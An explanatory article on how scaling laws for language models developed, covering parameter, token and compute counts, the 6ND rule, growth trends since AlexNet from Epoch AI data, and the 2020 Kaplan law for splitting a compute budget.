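# Trillion-parameter models and trillion-token datasets: how scaling laws came to set the size of AI training runs

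## Parameters, tokens and compute: what is being counted

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. Given a passage, it assigns a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that could come next. Its behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, which are adjusted little by little during training on a very large amount of text. Both the number of adjustable numbers and the amount of text have grown greatly. AlexNet, the image classifier that set off the current era in 2012, had tens of millions of adjustable numbers. *Kimi K3* (2026) describes a language model with 2.8 trillion.

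Training at this scale is so expensive that a developer usually gets one attempt and has to choose the model's size beforehand. Since 2020, developers have made that choice with the help of scaling laws, which are formulas that are fitted to many training runs and predict how well a larger run will turn out. They relate the number of parameters (N), the number of training tokens (D), the training compute (C) and the loss.

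### Parameters, tokens and steps

A parameter is one of the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. Nearly all of them are in matrices, rectangular tables of numbers by which each layer of the network multiplies its input. For the transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) approximates the number of parameters, N, as 12 × layers × width². The width is the length of the list of numbers that represents each token inside the network. OpenAI's GPT-3 has 96 layers and a width of 12,288, so the formula gives 173.9 billion parameters. OpenAI's paper on the model, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), gives the full count as 174.6 billion, usually rounded to 175 billion.

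Most of the difference is the embedding matrix, the table that turns each entry in the model's vocabulary into a list of numbers. Kaplan and colleagues leave it out of the count because their trends are cleaner without it, while Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues include it in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). The choice changes N by well under one percent for GPT-3, but embeddings make up almost a third of the 125 million parameters in the smallest model of the same family. In 2026, *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* still gave two counts of the parameters in use per token, 3.31 billion without the input embedding and 3.75 billion with it.

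A token is a word or piece of a word, and D is the number of tokens the model processes in training. A separate program, the tokenizer, splits the text into tokens. The tokenizer that Kaplan and colleagues used turned 16.2 billion words of web text into 22.9 billion tokens, or about 1.4 tokens per word. A different tokenizer would have produced a different count from the same text, so token counts from two developers are only roughly comparable. SK Telecom's *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), on a Korean model with 688 billion parameters, warns that its token counts may not match those published with the datasets it used.

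In each training step, the computer runs a batch of text through the model, calculates how to change every parameter so the model predicts that text slightly better, and makes the changes. GPT-3's batches held 3.2 million tokens. At that size, its 300 billion training tokens come to about 94,000 steps.

### What the loss measures

The loss is the average error in predicting the next token, and lower is better. For a single token, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The loss is 0.69 if that probability was one half and 2.30 if it was one in ten. A model that spread its probability evenly over a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, the size Kaplan and colleagues used, would have a loss of 10.8. Researchers average the loss over many tokens, usually from text held back from training.

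The loss cannot reach zero because, as *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) points out, the preceding words rarely determine the next one, and no amount of training changes that. The loss also doesn't measure what users care about, such as whether a model can fix a bug or answer a medical question. It is useful because it changes smoothly as models grow, which makes it possible to forecast.

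### Six operations per parameter per token

Training compute, C, is the number of arithmetic operations in a training run. The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP: one addition or one multiplication. For a model that uses all its parameters on every token, a short rule gives the total:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

The factor of 6 comes from counting the operations the network performs for one token. A tiny layer that turns three numbers into two has a 2-by-3 matrix, so six parameters. The computer multiplies each input by the matching parameter and adds the product to a running total. That makes one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 12 operations in all. The forward pass, the calculation that runs from the input to the prediction, consists almost entirely of layers like this one, so it takes about 2N operations per token.

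In the backward pass, the computer compares the prediction with the real next token and works back from the last layer to the first, finding how much a small change in each parameter would change the loss. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, derives the number of operations from the chain rule of calculus. For each layer, the computer calculates the slope of the loss with respect to the layer's parameters, which determines how to adjust them, and the slope with respect to the layer's inputs, which the preceding layer needs for its share of the calculation. Each slope takes a matrix multiplication as large as the forward one, so the tiny layer needs another 12 operations for each, or 24 in all. With the forward pass, that makes 36 operations for six parameters, or 2 per parameter going forward and 4 coming back. Training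 a whole network of N parameters on D tokens therefore takes 6ND operations.

The rule leaves out some work, mainly part of attention, the mechanism that relates each token to the others in the passage. Attention includes multiplications that involve no parameters, and the number of these per token rises with the length of the passage. How To Scale Your Model gives the ratio of this extra work to the rest as the passage length divided by eight times the model's width. For GPT-3, with passages of 2,048 tokens, that is about 2 percent. In a model with a width of around 8,000, the extra work would equal the rest only at passages of about 64,000 tokens.

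Hoffmann and colleagues checked the rule against an itemised count for six models with 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters. The count ranged from 1 percent below the rule to 10 percent above it, which is close enough for choosing a model's size.

For GPT-3 the sum is:

C ≈ 6 × (175 × 10⁹) × (300 × 10⁹) = 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* gives GPT-3's training compute as 3.14 × 10²³ floating-point operations, calculated from the unrounded parameter count. A machine performing a thousand trillion operations per second would need about ten years to do them.

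Developers buy compute as chips and days, so the same total can also be calculated from the hardware, as number of chips × time × peak speed × the fraction of peak speed that the chips achieve. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, which explains how the research group fills in its database of AI models, puts the last factor at 30 to 50 percent for large training runs. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on Nvidia's V100 chips, which peak at 125 trillion operations a second. At 30 percent of that speed, the run would have taken roughly 97,000 chip-days, or a little over three months on a thousand chips.

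When a developer publishes neither the parameter and token counts nor the hardware used, outsiders have to guess the training compute. Epoch AI considers its most speculative entries accurate only to within a factor of 30 in either direction.

The International AI Safety Report 2026 estimates that the largest training runs probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. That is about 300 times the compute used to train GPT-3. The European Commission's *General FAQ* gives 10²³ FLOP, about a third of GPT-3's total, as a threshold that helps decide whether the European Union's AI Act treats a model as general-purpose.

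### Power laws

A power law is a relation in which multiplying one quantity by a fixed factor always multiplies the other by a fixed factor. Suppose, with invented numbers, that every tenfold increase in parameters multiplies the loss by 0.8:

| Parameters (N) | Loss | Logarithm of N | Logarithm of loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 4.00 | 6 | 0.602 |
| 10 million | 3.20 | 7 | 0.505 |
| 100 million | 2.56 | 8 | 0.408 |
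| 1 billion | 2.05 | 9 | 0.311 |

On ordinary axes these points make a curve that drops steeply and then flattens. Their logarithms make a straight line, because from each row to the next the third column rises by 1 and the fourth falls by 0.097. If loss = a × N^(−α), then log(loss) = log(a) − α × log(N), which is the equation of a line with slope −α. Here α is 0.097.

Because the line is straight, a researcher can train a set of small models, draw the line through their losses and extend it to predict the loss of a larger model before anyone trains it. This assumes that the line stays straight up to that size. It can't stay straight forever, because the predicted loss would eventually fall below the limit set by the unpredictability of text itself.

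Each tenfold increase in model size in the table lowers the loss by less than the one before, first by 0.80, then 0.64, then 0.51. Real slopes can be even flatter. Kaplan and colleagues found that doubling N multiplied the loss by about 0.95.

### Total and active parameters

GPT-3 is a dense model, meaning that it uses all its parameters on every token. Many of the largest recent models are mixture-of-experts models, in which some layers contain many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and the model sends each token through only a few of them. These models therefore have two parameter counts. Total parameters are all those in the model, and active parameters are those it uses on one token.

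A model might have 10 billion parameters that every token uses, plus 64 experts of 2 billion parameters each, with each token using two experts. It would have 138 billion total parameters but only 14 billion active ones per token. Training it on a trillion tokens would take about 6 × 14 billion × 1 trillion, or 8.4 × 10²² FLOP. Using the total parameter count instead would give an estimate about ten times too high, so Epoch AI counts only the active experts when it estimates compute.

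The total parameter count still matters because the hardware has to hold every expert in memory. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of Mixtral 8x7B, an open model with 47 billion total and 13 billion active parameters, which needs the memory of a 47-billion-parameter model and roughly the compute of a 13-billion-parameter one.

"A trillion parameters" is an ambiguous description because it doesn't specify how many parameters are active for each token. Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025) reports 1 trillion total parameters but only 32 billion active, so by the 6ND rule it took less than a fifth as much compute per training token as GPT-3. *Kimi K3* has 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active, still fewer than in GPT-3.

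The choice of N also changes the number of tokens per parameter, D/N, which is the usual summary of how a developer split a compute budget. *Does the Mixer Matter?* (2026), a study of very small models, reports about 25 training tokens per active parameter for its mixture-of-experts models, which is a typical amount. Per stored parameter, the same runs used about 7 tokens for models with 16 experts and 4 for models with 32, which is far too little data by that measure.

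### Tokens processed and unique tokens

The number of tokens in a dataset can differ from the number a model processes in training. One full pass through the dataset is an epoch, and a developer who is short of text can train for several. If a developer has 50 billion unique tokens of text in a rare language and trains on all of it four times, the model processes 200 billion tokens. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) gives the total as D = U × epochs, where U is the number of unique tokens. The compute formula uses the 200 billion figure because a repeated token takes as much arithmetic as a new one.

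Lovelace and colleagues note that each further pass over the same text helps a model less than the one before, and that enough repetition can make the loss rise. A scaling law that treats every token as new will therefore predict too low a loss for a run that repeats its data.

When training GPT-3, OpenAI sampled the sources it rated highly more often than their size would suggest, so the training run covered Wikipedia 3.4 times but less than half of the filtered web crawl. The figures in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* imply that the 300 billion tokens processed included roughly 240 billion unique ones, out of about 500 billion available. "The size of the dataset" could mean any of these three numbers. For A.X K2, SK Telecom collected about 16.2 trillion candidate tokens but pre-trained on 8.2 trillion because it had neither the compute nor the time to use the rest.

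### One budget, many possible models

A developer often knows the compute budget before anything else, as Hoffmann and colleagues observe, because it follows from how many chips are available and for how long. SK Telecom started from 512 of Nvidia's B200 chips for about 70 days. Since C ≈ 6ND, fixing C fixes the product of N and D, and a larger model has to make do with fewer tokens. GPT-3's budget would have paid for any of these dense models:

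| Parameters (N) | Tokens (D) | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion | 52.5 billion | 0.05 |
| 175 billion (GPT-3) | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| 50 billion | 1.05 trillion | 21 |
| 10 billion | 5.25 trillion | 525 |

All four take the same compute to train, but they would not perform equally well. A model with too few parameters cannot represent all the patterns in its training text, however long it trains, and a model trained on too few tokens wastes much of its capacity. The compute-optimal split, which gives the lowest loss for the budget, lies between these extremes. The practical question is how large a model should be, and how much data it should train on, for a given compute budget. Under OpenAI's 2020 scaling law, most of any extra compute should go into parameters, while under DeepMind's 2022 law, parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion.

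A developer who expects heavy use may accept a somewhat higher loss in exchange for a model that takes less compute to run. A finished model needs a forward pass, about 2N operations, for every token it reads or writes, so the 10-billion-parameter model in the table would need less than a sixteenth as much compute per token as GPT-3. SK Telecom made this kind of trade with A.X K2, prioritizing the speed of the finished model over a strictly compute-optimal training run.

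## AlexNet and the growth of models and datasets since 2012

AlexNet is a neural network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, such as breeds of dog and types of vehicle. Three researchers at the University of Toronto built it and used it to win the 2012 ImageNet image-recognition contest by a wide margin. It had 60 million parameters and was trained on 1.2 million labelled images, according to *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2017), a reprint of the original paper. On test images, its first guess was wrong 37.5 percent of the time, and its top five guesses were all wrong 17 percent of the time.

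Graphics card memory limited the network's size. The team had two Nvidia GTX 580 cards with 3 gigabytes each, and one card could not hold both the network and the intermediate results that training has to keep. They put half the network on each card, and the halves exchanged data only at certain layers. Training took five to six days.

The network was also very large for its data, with 50 parameters for every image. Each label picked one of 1,000 categories and so carried about 10 bits of information, which made about 12 million bits in total, or a fifth of a bit per parameter. A network this large relative to its data can overfit, meaning that it memorises its training images and does badly on new ones. The team tried to prevent this by training on randomly cropped and mirrored copies of the images, and by switching off a random half of the neurons in some layers at each step.

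OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, a 2018 analysis better known as "AI and Compute", puts AlexNet's training compute at about 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. GPT-3 took about 670,000 times as much. The 6ND rule would give only a twelfth of the right figure for AlexNet, because the model's early layers apply the same small set of parameters at many positions in each image. The rule suits language models, which use each parameter once per token.

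### Rules of thumb before 2020

In 2012, people building models had rules of thumb for choosing a model's size, but no formula. An old rule from statistics is to have about ten training examples per parameter. AlexNet would have needed 600 million images by that rule, 500 times as many as it had. The theory behind such rules puts an upper limit on a model's error on new examples. *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness, Narang and colleagues, 2017) explains that this theory often assumes a dataset much larger than the model's capacity. When that assumption fails, the limit is usually too loose to be useful.

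Another rule set the number of training examples needed per category, regardless of the model's size. The textbook *Deep Learning* (2016), by Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville, suggested around 5,000 labelled examples per category for acceptable performance, and at least 10 million in total to match or exceed human performance. ImageNet had about 1,200 per category.

As a rule, researchers made the model as large as their hardware allowed and then tried to keep it from overfitting. Hestness and colleagues remark that researchers found it easier to use extra parameters than to work out how many the data required.

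Almost everyone believed that more data would help. In *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era* (2017), Sun, Shrivastava and colleagues asked several researchers what they expected from a much larger dataset. The researchers expected some gain, with diminishing returns. Few people had acted on the belief. Five years after AlexNet, graphics cards were much faster and networks had grown to 101 layers or more, but researchers still trained them on the same million or so ImageNet images because there was no larger collection that people had checked by hand.

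Builders could not use these rules to calculate how much ten times the data would improve a model, or whether the money would have been better spent on a bigger model. In 2017 two groups tried to measure this.

### Google's 300 million images

Sun and colleagues used JFT-300M, an internal Google collection of 300 million web images with 375 million labels in 18,291 categories. Software assigned the labels using web pages and user feedback, and about a fifth of them were wrong.

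The team trained a 101-layer network on random subsets of 10, 30 and 100 million images and on the full set of 300 million, making four passes over each. They then used each trained network as the starting point for other tasks, such as finding and naming the objects in a photograph. The scores rose with the logarithm of the dataset's size, so multiplying the data by a given factor added about the same number of points each time. Pre-training on the full set, which had about 250 times as many images as ImageNet, gave a score of 36.7 out of 100 on COCO, a standard test of object detection, compared with 34.3 for pre-training on ImageNet.

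The larger dataset helped larger networks more. A 50-layer network gained 1.87 points from it, and a 152-layer network gained 3. An earlier group had seen no further benefit when it trained on 100 million images, and Sun and colleagues suspected that its networks, AlexNet and another early design, had been too small to benefit from that many. Someone who increased only the dataset or only the network could therefore conclude that further increases would not help.

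The experiment can't show whether the gain came from more data or more compute, because the two rose together. Four passes over 300 million images take 30 times as much compute as four passes over 10 million. The largest run took two months on 50 graphics cards, and its detection score was still rising when it ended, from 35.0 after 1.3 passes to 36.1 after 2.6 and 36.8 after four. The team thought it had, if anything, underestimated the value of data, because it had used training settings developed for a million images.

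A logarithmic trend can't continue indefinitely either, because a score capped at 100 can't keep rising by equal steps. Four data points over a 30-fold range are too few to tell a logarithm from a shallow power law.

### Baidu's power laws

Hestness and colleagues, at the Chinese technology company Baidu, ran a broader study of leading networks for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. They cut each training set into random subsets, starting in some cases at 0.1 percent of the data and roughly doubling from there. For each subset they searched for the model size that gave the lowest error on a fixed set of held-out examples. The project used about 50 years of graphics-card time.

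In every domain the error of the best model fell as a power law in the number of training examples, m:

error ≈ a × m^(−β)

The last column below follows from the exponent β, on the assumption that the power law continues.

| Task | Measure of error | β | Increase in data that halves the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification | Wrong first guesses | 0.309 | 9-fold |
| Speech recognition | Wrong characters | 0.299 | 10-fold |
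| German-to-English translation | Wrong tokens | 0.128 | 220-fold |
| Character language model | Loss | 0.094 | 1,600-fold |
| Word language model | Loss | 0.066 | 36,000-fold |

Theory had led Hestness and colleagues to expect exponents of 0.5 or 1. The exponent is 0.5, for example, when someone estimates a coin's bias by counting heads, because the typical error shrinks with the square root of the number of flips. Four times as many flips halve the error. For language, error fell far more slowly as the amount of data grew, and the team had no explanation for the exponents they measured.

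Better designs changed the slope surprisingly little. Word language models built on two quite different kinds of network had almost exactly the same exponent. Changing the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the parameters, lowered the loss of character models by about 5 percent at every dataset size but left the exponent nearly unchanged. On a logarithmic chart, the line shifted down and kept almost the same slope. If that holds generally, a better design has the same effect as multiplying the amount of data by a fixed factor, and developers can compare designs with less compute by using small datasets.

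The straight line held only over a middle range of dataset sizes. With fewer than about 25 images per category, the image classifiers did no better than guessing. With enough data, a model of fixed size stopped improving. A speech model with 1.7 million parameters levelled off at around 170 hours of audio, and one with 6 million at around 860 hours.

The best model size also followed a power law in dataset size, with an exponent of about 0.57 for images and between 0.69 and 0.92 for language. At 0.69, ten times as much text called for about five times as many parameters, so data grew faster than models. This does not directly conflict with the Kaplan law of 2020, which put most extra compute into parameters, because Baidu's team looked for the model that best fit a given dataset and did not hold compute fixed.

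When the larger language models' results drifted above the line, the team took it as a sign of poor settings and searched harder for better ones until the results came back to the line, or close. That is reasonable engineering, and the improved results are real, but it makes the neatness of the lines somewhat circular, because the expected answer influenced where the team looked hardest. The experiments also covered a small range by later standards. The longest runs took six weeks, memory often ran out, and the largest language dataset had around 400 million words, several hundred times fewer than GPT-3's 300 billion tokens.

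*A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* (2019) points out that the earlier studies had established a power law relating error to dataset size but offered no way to predict the error of a particular model on a particular amount of data. This was their main omission, because a developer choosing between a larger model and a larger dataset needs that prediction.

### The growth of training compute

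Developers were meanwhile using far more compute to train models, whether or not they had a scaling law to guide them. For "AI and Compute", OpenAI estimated the compute used for well-known results from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero, the Go-playing program that DeepMind announced in 2017. It counted operations where a paper gave enough detail, and otherwise worked from the hardware and training time. The two methods give similar estimates for AlexNet, 4.7 × 10¹⁷ and 5.0 × 10¹⁷ FLOP.

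Over those five years the compute in the largest runs rose 300,000-fold, doubling every 3.4 months. (AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* gives 3.5 months, the figure in the first version of OpenAI's analysis.) From 1959 to 2012 the doubling time had been about two years, close to the pace at which chips improved. Faster chips explain part of the change, but OpenAI attributed most of it to researchers who found ways to use more chips at once and were willing to pay for them. Most results from 2012 to 2014 used one to eight graphics cards, while large projects in the next two years used 10 to 100.

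Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, soon questioned how long the growth in training compute could last. OpenAI estimated that the largest runs used hardware costing a few million dollars and that the world's total hardware budget was a trillion dollars a year. If compute grew tenfold each year and prices stayed constant, a 5-million-dollar cluster would become a trillion-dollar one in a little over five years. OpenAI nevertheless warned against being confident that the trend would stop in the short term.

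Growth in training compute slowed but remained fast. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on 5 November 2026, estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown 5-fold a year since 2020, with a 90 percent interval of 4-fold to 6-fold. At that rate, compute doubles every 5.2 months, and the total increase since 2020 is about 10,000-fold. Developers achieved this with more chips, longer training and better hardware, and the cost of training rose about 3.5-fold a year.

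Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, the largest figure Epoch AI lists for any model. If compute had grown tenfold every year from AlphaGo Zero, the largest runs would have passed 10³⁰ FLOP by then. The 2018 trend line fitted the preceding five years well, but within eight years it was too high by a factor of thousands. Part of the reason is that OpenAI had picked results that used a lot of compute for their time, and the line ended at AlphaGo Zero, an extreme case that few projects matched for years.

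### How Epoch AI chooses its models

These growth rates depend on which models are included. Epoch AI tracks more than 3,500 models and marks some of them as notable. A model qualifies if it advanced the state of the art, had over a million monthly users, was expensive to train, was highly cited or had comparable historical significance. The citation threshold was 1,000 in 2022 and is 5,000 in Epoch AI's current documentation. Training counts as expensive if it cost more than both a million dollars and 1 percent of the cost of the most expensive model so far. Staff can also add a model at their discretion.

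Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025) treats frontier models as a separate group, made up of those that ranked among the ten with the most training compute when they were released. The measured growth rate depends on the group. The dataset reports that training compute for AI models has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010, slightly slower than for frontier language models since 2020.

The cost criterion complicates measurements of growth because it selects models for being large. Few models from the early 2010s could have met it, but many recent ones do. The citation criterion has the opposite bias, since new models have had little time to collect citations. Neither bias is likely to produce a 10,000-fold increase, but they could easily change an annual growth rate by a few tenths.

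### Parameter counts since 1950

AlexNet's success does not appear to have come from a sudden leap in model size. Epoch AI's *Parameter Counts in Machine Learning*, a 2021 study of 139 systems, found no jump in parameter counts in any domain in 2011 or 2012. Counts had been doubling every 18 to 24 months since 2000 and continued to do so. The study suggests that neural networks had been improving steadily and overtook competing methods in 2012, though Epoch AI called the support for this weak because the study had few systems per domain and its selection favoured academic papers and large models.

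The break came later and in language. Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Model Sizes and the Parameter Gap*, extended the data to 238 models. They describe language models as growing by seven orders of magnitude (factors of ten) from 1950 to 2018, and by another five in the four years to 2022. Their fitted trends, across all domains, are:

| Period and models | Orders of magnitude per year | Doubling time |
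|---|---|---|
| 1952 to 2018 | 0.1 | 39 months |
| 2018 to 2022 | 0.9 | 4 months |
| 2018 to 2022, below 20 billion parameters | 0.5 | 8 months |
| 2018 to 2022, above 70 billion parameters | 0 | No trend |

Growth accelerated by either measure, but 3.6 orders of magnitude in four years describes it better than five. The lower figure follows from a rate of 0.9 orders of magnitude a year and amounts to a factor of about 4,000, instead of 100,000. The higher figure compares a typical model at the start of the period, with about 30 million parameters, to the largest model at the end, with about 2 trillion. AlexNet already had 60 million parameters six years before the period began.

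Parameter counts took off around 2018. The transformer, introduced the year before, may have made extra parameters more worthwhile. Villalobos and colleagues point to growing interest in language, where models have many parameters for the compute they use. The largest experiments of the preceding years had often been in games, and a program such as AlphaGo Zero used most of its compute to play against itself. That would also explain why compute took off years before parameter counts did.

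Counting mixture-of-experts models exaggerates the growth of the largest models. Switch, a Google model of this kind from 2021, has more than a trillion parameters, but Epoch AI estimates that training it took only about a quarter as much compute as training GPT-3. Villalobos and colleagues found that language models above 70 billion parameters got slightly smaller over time, but the decline disappeared when they removed Switch and another early mixture-of-experts model. The largest dense model on Epoch AI's list up to mid-2022 is Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, about a quarter as many as the largest model of any kind.

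Parameter counts are much less well documented after 2022. Since GPT-4 in 2023, the developers of the leading closed models have mostly kept their counts secret, so estimates of those models' sizes are largely guesswork. Epoch AI can chart only the models for which it has a number, so a chart of recent parameter counts shows mostly open models. The largest published count for a language model has grown little since 2022. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters in 2026 is only 1.4 times the 2022 maximum, and for a time developers turned to smaller models trained on far more text.

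### The gap between 20 and 70 billion

The table is split at 20 and 70 billion parameters because developers released very few language models between those sizes after GPT-3 appeared in 2020, though they released many smaller ones and a good number of larger ones. To test whether this gap could be due to chance, Villalobos and colleagues assumed steady exponential growth with random scatter, simulated 10,000 histories and measured the widest gap in each. A gap as wide as the real one had a probability of about 1 in 100,000. For language models alone, where the gap actually occurs, the probability was 1 in 50, which is much weaker evidence against chance.

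One of their two favoured explanations is a memory limit like the one Krizhevsky's team had faced. A graphics card of the time could hold 1 or 2 billion parameters during training, so one machine with 8 or 16 cards could manage up to about 20 billion. Larger models had to be spread over several machines, which had slower connections between them and required a good deal of new software. Once a team had done that work, it had little reason to stop at 30 billion. The other explanation is competition. GPT-3 was ten times the size of any earlier language model, and developers who wanted to beat it assumed they needed a model at least as large.

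The evidence doesn't settle the matter. The developers whom Villalobos and colleagues contacted did not describe the training limit as a major factor. EleutherAI, a research collective, did stop at 20 billion parameters, but it said this was so that users could run the finished model on a single card. Another theory is that rich laboratories built the large models and everyone else built the small ones. It fails because the rich laboratories also built plenty of small models, yet built none of medium size.

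Villalobos and colleagues expected the gap to close within a couple of years, and it did. Epoch AI's list includes LLaMA-65B and Falcon-40B from early 2023, Yi-34B from later that year and Qwen2.5-32B from 2024. There was nothing inherently wrong with a size of around 40 billion parameters, which favours explanations based on habit and competition over a fixed technical barrier. However, better training software would also have lowered any technical barrier.

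### Datasets

Language datasets have grown 3.7-fold a year, according to Epoch AI, and the largest now have tens of trillions of words. On Epoch's list, the original transformer of June 2017 had 1.9 billion words or tokens of training data and Llama 3.1 of July 2024 had 16 trillion. Growth between those two models was about 3.6-fold a year, close to the overall rate.

An earlier estimate, from 2022, was only 0.2 orders of magnitude a year, or about 1.7-fold. Most of the difference comes from the period covered. The earlier estimate fitted a single line to 79 language systems going back to 1990, and datasets grew slowly for much of that time, so the line doesn't match the growth rate of either the slow period or the fast one that followed. The estimate also included some tiny datasets. As late as 2014, notable language models sometimes trained on fewer than a million words, while after 2016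 nearly all trained on more than 100 million. Fitting a single line to parameter counts would cause the same problem, since they grew by twelve orders of magnitude over 72 years, an average of 0.17 a year, which is far below the rate after 2018.

A smaller problem is that the units differ. Our World in Data's *Data points used to train notable artificial intelligence systems* counts unique examples, which are images in one domain and words or tokens in another, so AlexNet's 1.2 million images can't be compared directly with GPT-3's text. The entries for language models are also inconsistent. Epoch AI lists 1.5 trillion for the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 and 2 trillion for the 70-billion version, although Meta trained both on 2 trillion tokens. The 1.5 trillion figure looks like a conversion to words, at three quarters of a word per token. An error of that size hardly matters for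 a trend that spans a factor of thousands.

Missing information can cause larger errors. The largest dataset on the list is 150 trillion tokens, for gpt-oss-120b, an open model that OpenAI released in August 2025. The list gives 23 trillion for the smaller gpt-oss-20b. OpenAI did not publish exact token counts for either model. Dividing Epoch AI's compute estimate for the larger model by six times its 5.1 billion active parameters gives 160 trillion, so the listed token count was probably calculated from compute using the 6ND rule. If so, any error in the compute estimate carries over to the dataset size, and OpenAI may never have had a dataset that large.

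The largest public collections of text, before filtering, are only about ten times the size of the largest training sets. If training sets kept growing 3.7-fold a year, they would grow tenfold in less than two years, which is why forecasters began to ask when the text would run out.

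## GPT-3 and the 2020 scaling law

In January 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published a formula for dividing a compute budget between parameters and tokens, which Baidu's 2017 power laws had not provided. They concluded that most extra compute should go into parameters, and for the next two years developers of dense models did roughly that.

### The experiment

The team trained transformers with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, not counting embeddings, so the largest had about two million times as many as the smallest. The text came from WebText2, a collection of 20.3 million web pages linked from Reddit. Each link had at least 3 "karma" points, a rough sign that someone had found the page worth reading. Dataset size varied much less than model size, about a thousandfold, from a subset of 22 million tokens to the full collection of 23 billion.

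A standard run had 250,000 steps of about half a million tokens each, for a total of 131 billion tokens, or almost six passes over the collection. To study shorter training, the team read off the loss partway through these runs. This shortcut later proved to be one reason the advice on splitting compute was wrong. Other runs varied the batch size, the length of the passages and the shape of the network.

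The results fitted three power laws, each of which holds when the other two factors are not the limit:

loss = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

loss = (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095

loss = (2.7 × 10²⁸ / C)^0.050

For the first law, the team trained models of many sizes on the full collection until they were close to convergence, the point at which more training barely lowers the loss. For the second, it trained a single model of about 700 million parameters on subsets of the text and ended each run when the loss on held-out text stopped falling. D in that law is therefore the number of unique tokens. The third law gives the lowest loss that a model of any size reached for a given amount of compute, with an adjustment for batch size.

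| Quantity increased | Exponent | Drop in loss from doubling it | Drop in loss from a tenfold increase | Increase that halves the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 0.076 | 5% | 16% | 9,000-fold |
| Unique tokens | 0.095 | 6% | 20% | 1,500-fold |
| Compute | 0.050 | 3% | 11% | 1,000,000-fold |

Under the first law, a model with a million parameters has a loss of about 4.0, and one with a billion has a loss of about 2.4. The large constants in the formulas change with the tokenizer, so they have no deeper meaning. The exponents matter more. They are small, so halving the loss takes a million times the compute, if the law holds that far.

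Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of the lines bending at the upper end. They had no theory to explain the exponents, and warned that without one it was hard to know when to trust the laws.

A transformer's shape had little effect on its loss. A model with 6 very wide layers came within 3 percent of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers and about the same number of parameters. This left the number of parameters as the main design choice for someone building a transformer. The kind of network did matter, since LSTMs, an older design that reads text one token at a time, predicted the early tokens of a passage as well as transformers did but fell behind on the later ones.

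### How to split a compute budget

To work out the best split, the team fitted the loss during training as the sum of two parts:

loss = (6.5 × 10¹³ / N)^0.077 + (2,100 / S)^0.76

S is the number of training steps. The first part is a floor that depends on the model's size and that more training can't lower, while the second part shrinks as training goes on. Compute is 6 × N × B × S, where B is the number of tokens in a batch, so with a fixed amount of compute, a larger model has a lower floor but trains for fewer steps.

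Suppose a developer makes the model 1 percent larger and trains it for 1 percent fewer steps to keep compute the same. The first part of the loss falls by 0.077 percent, and the second rises by 0.76 percent. The two changes cancel when the second part is about a tenth of the first (0.077 / 0.76). The split between size and steps is then the best one, because no change in size helps. This ratio between the two parts of the loss is the same for every budget.

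If the two parts keep a fixed ratio, they have to shrink at the same rate as the budget grows. For each 1 percent cut in the loss, N has to rise by roughly 13 percent (1 / 0.077) and S by only 1.3 percent (1 / 0.76). The most efficient batch size also grows as the loss falls, by about 5 percent (1 / 0.21, from a separate fit). Compute is the product of the three, so it rises by about 19 percent, and parameters account for 13 of those 19 points. That makes N grow as roughly C^0.68. Kaplan and colleagues give 0.71 for this calculation and 0.73 for the best model sizes in their actual runs. The measured figure became the Kaplan law:

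N ∝ C^0.73 and D ∝ C^0.27

Parameters get most of the compute because the loss responds so weakly to them. Slightly lowering the floor that model size sets on the loss takes a much larger model, whereas a few extra training steps are enough to keep the rest of the loss in proportion.

With 1,000 times the compute, the best model has about 155 times as many parameters (1,000^0.73) and trains on about 6.5 times as many tokens (1,000^0.27), so the number of tokens per parameter falls 24-fold. Most of the extra tokens go into batches about 5 times larger, and the number of steps rises by only a quarter. This suited companies that could buy more chips but did not want to wait longer, because many chips can share a large batch, while steps have to run one after another.

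### Why stop before convergence?

The derivation also determines when to stop training. At the best split, the second part of the loss is a tenth of the first, so training ends with the loss about 10 percent above the lowest the model could reach. Researchers at the time usually trained until a model seemed to have converged, which Kaplan and colleagues took to mean about 2 percent above that minimum.

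Under the Kaplan law, a model with a billion parameters and a loss floor of about 2.4 stops training at a loss of about 2.6. A model with 370 million parameters can reach the same loss if it trains to within 2 percent of its own, higher floor, but it needs nearly eight times as many steps and almost three times the compute. Loss falls slowly near the floor, so the same compute lowers it more in a bigger model that is still improving quickly.

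By the same formulas, a model between 0.6 and 2.2 times the ideal size needs at most 20 percent more compute to reach a given loss. Developers can therefore train a somewhat smaller model, which takes less compute to run, with little extra training compute.

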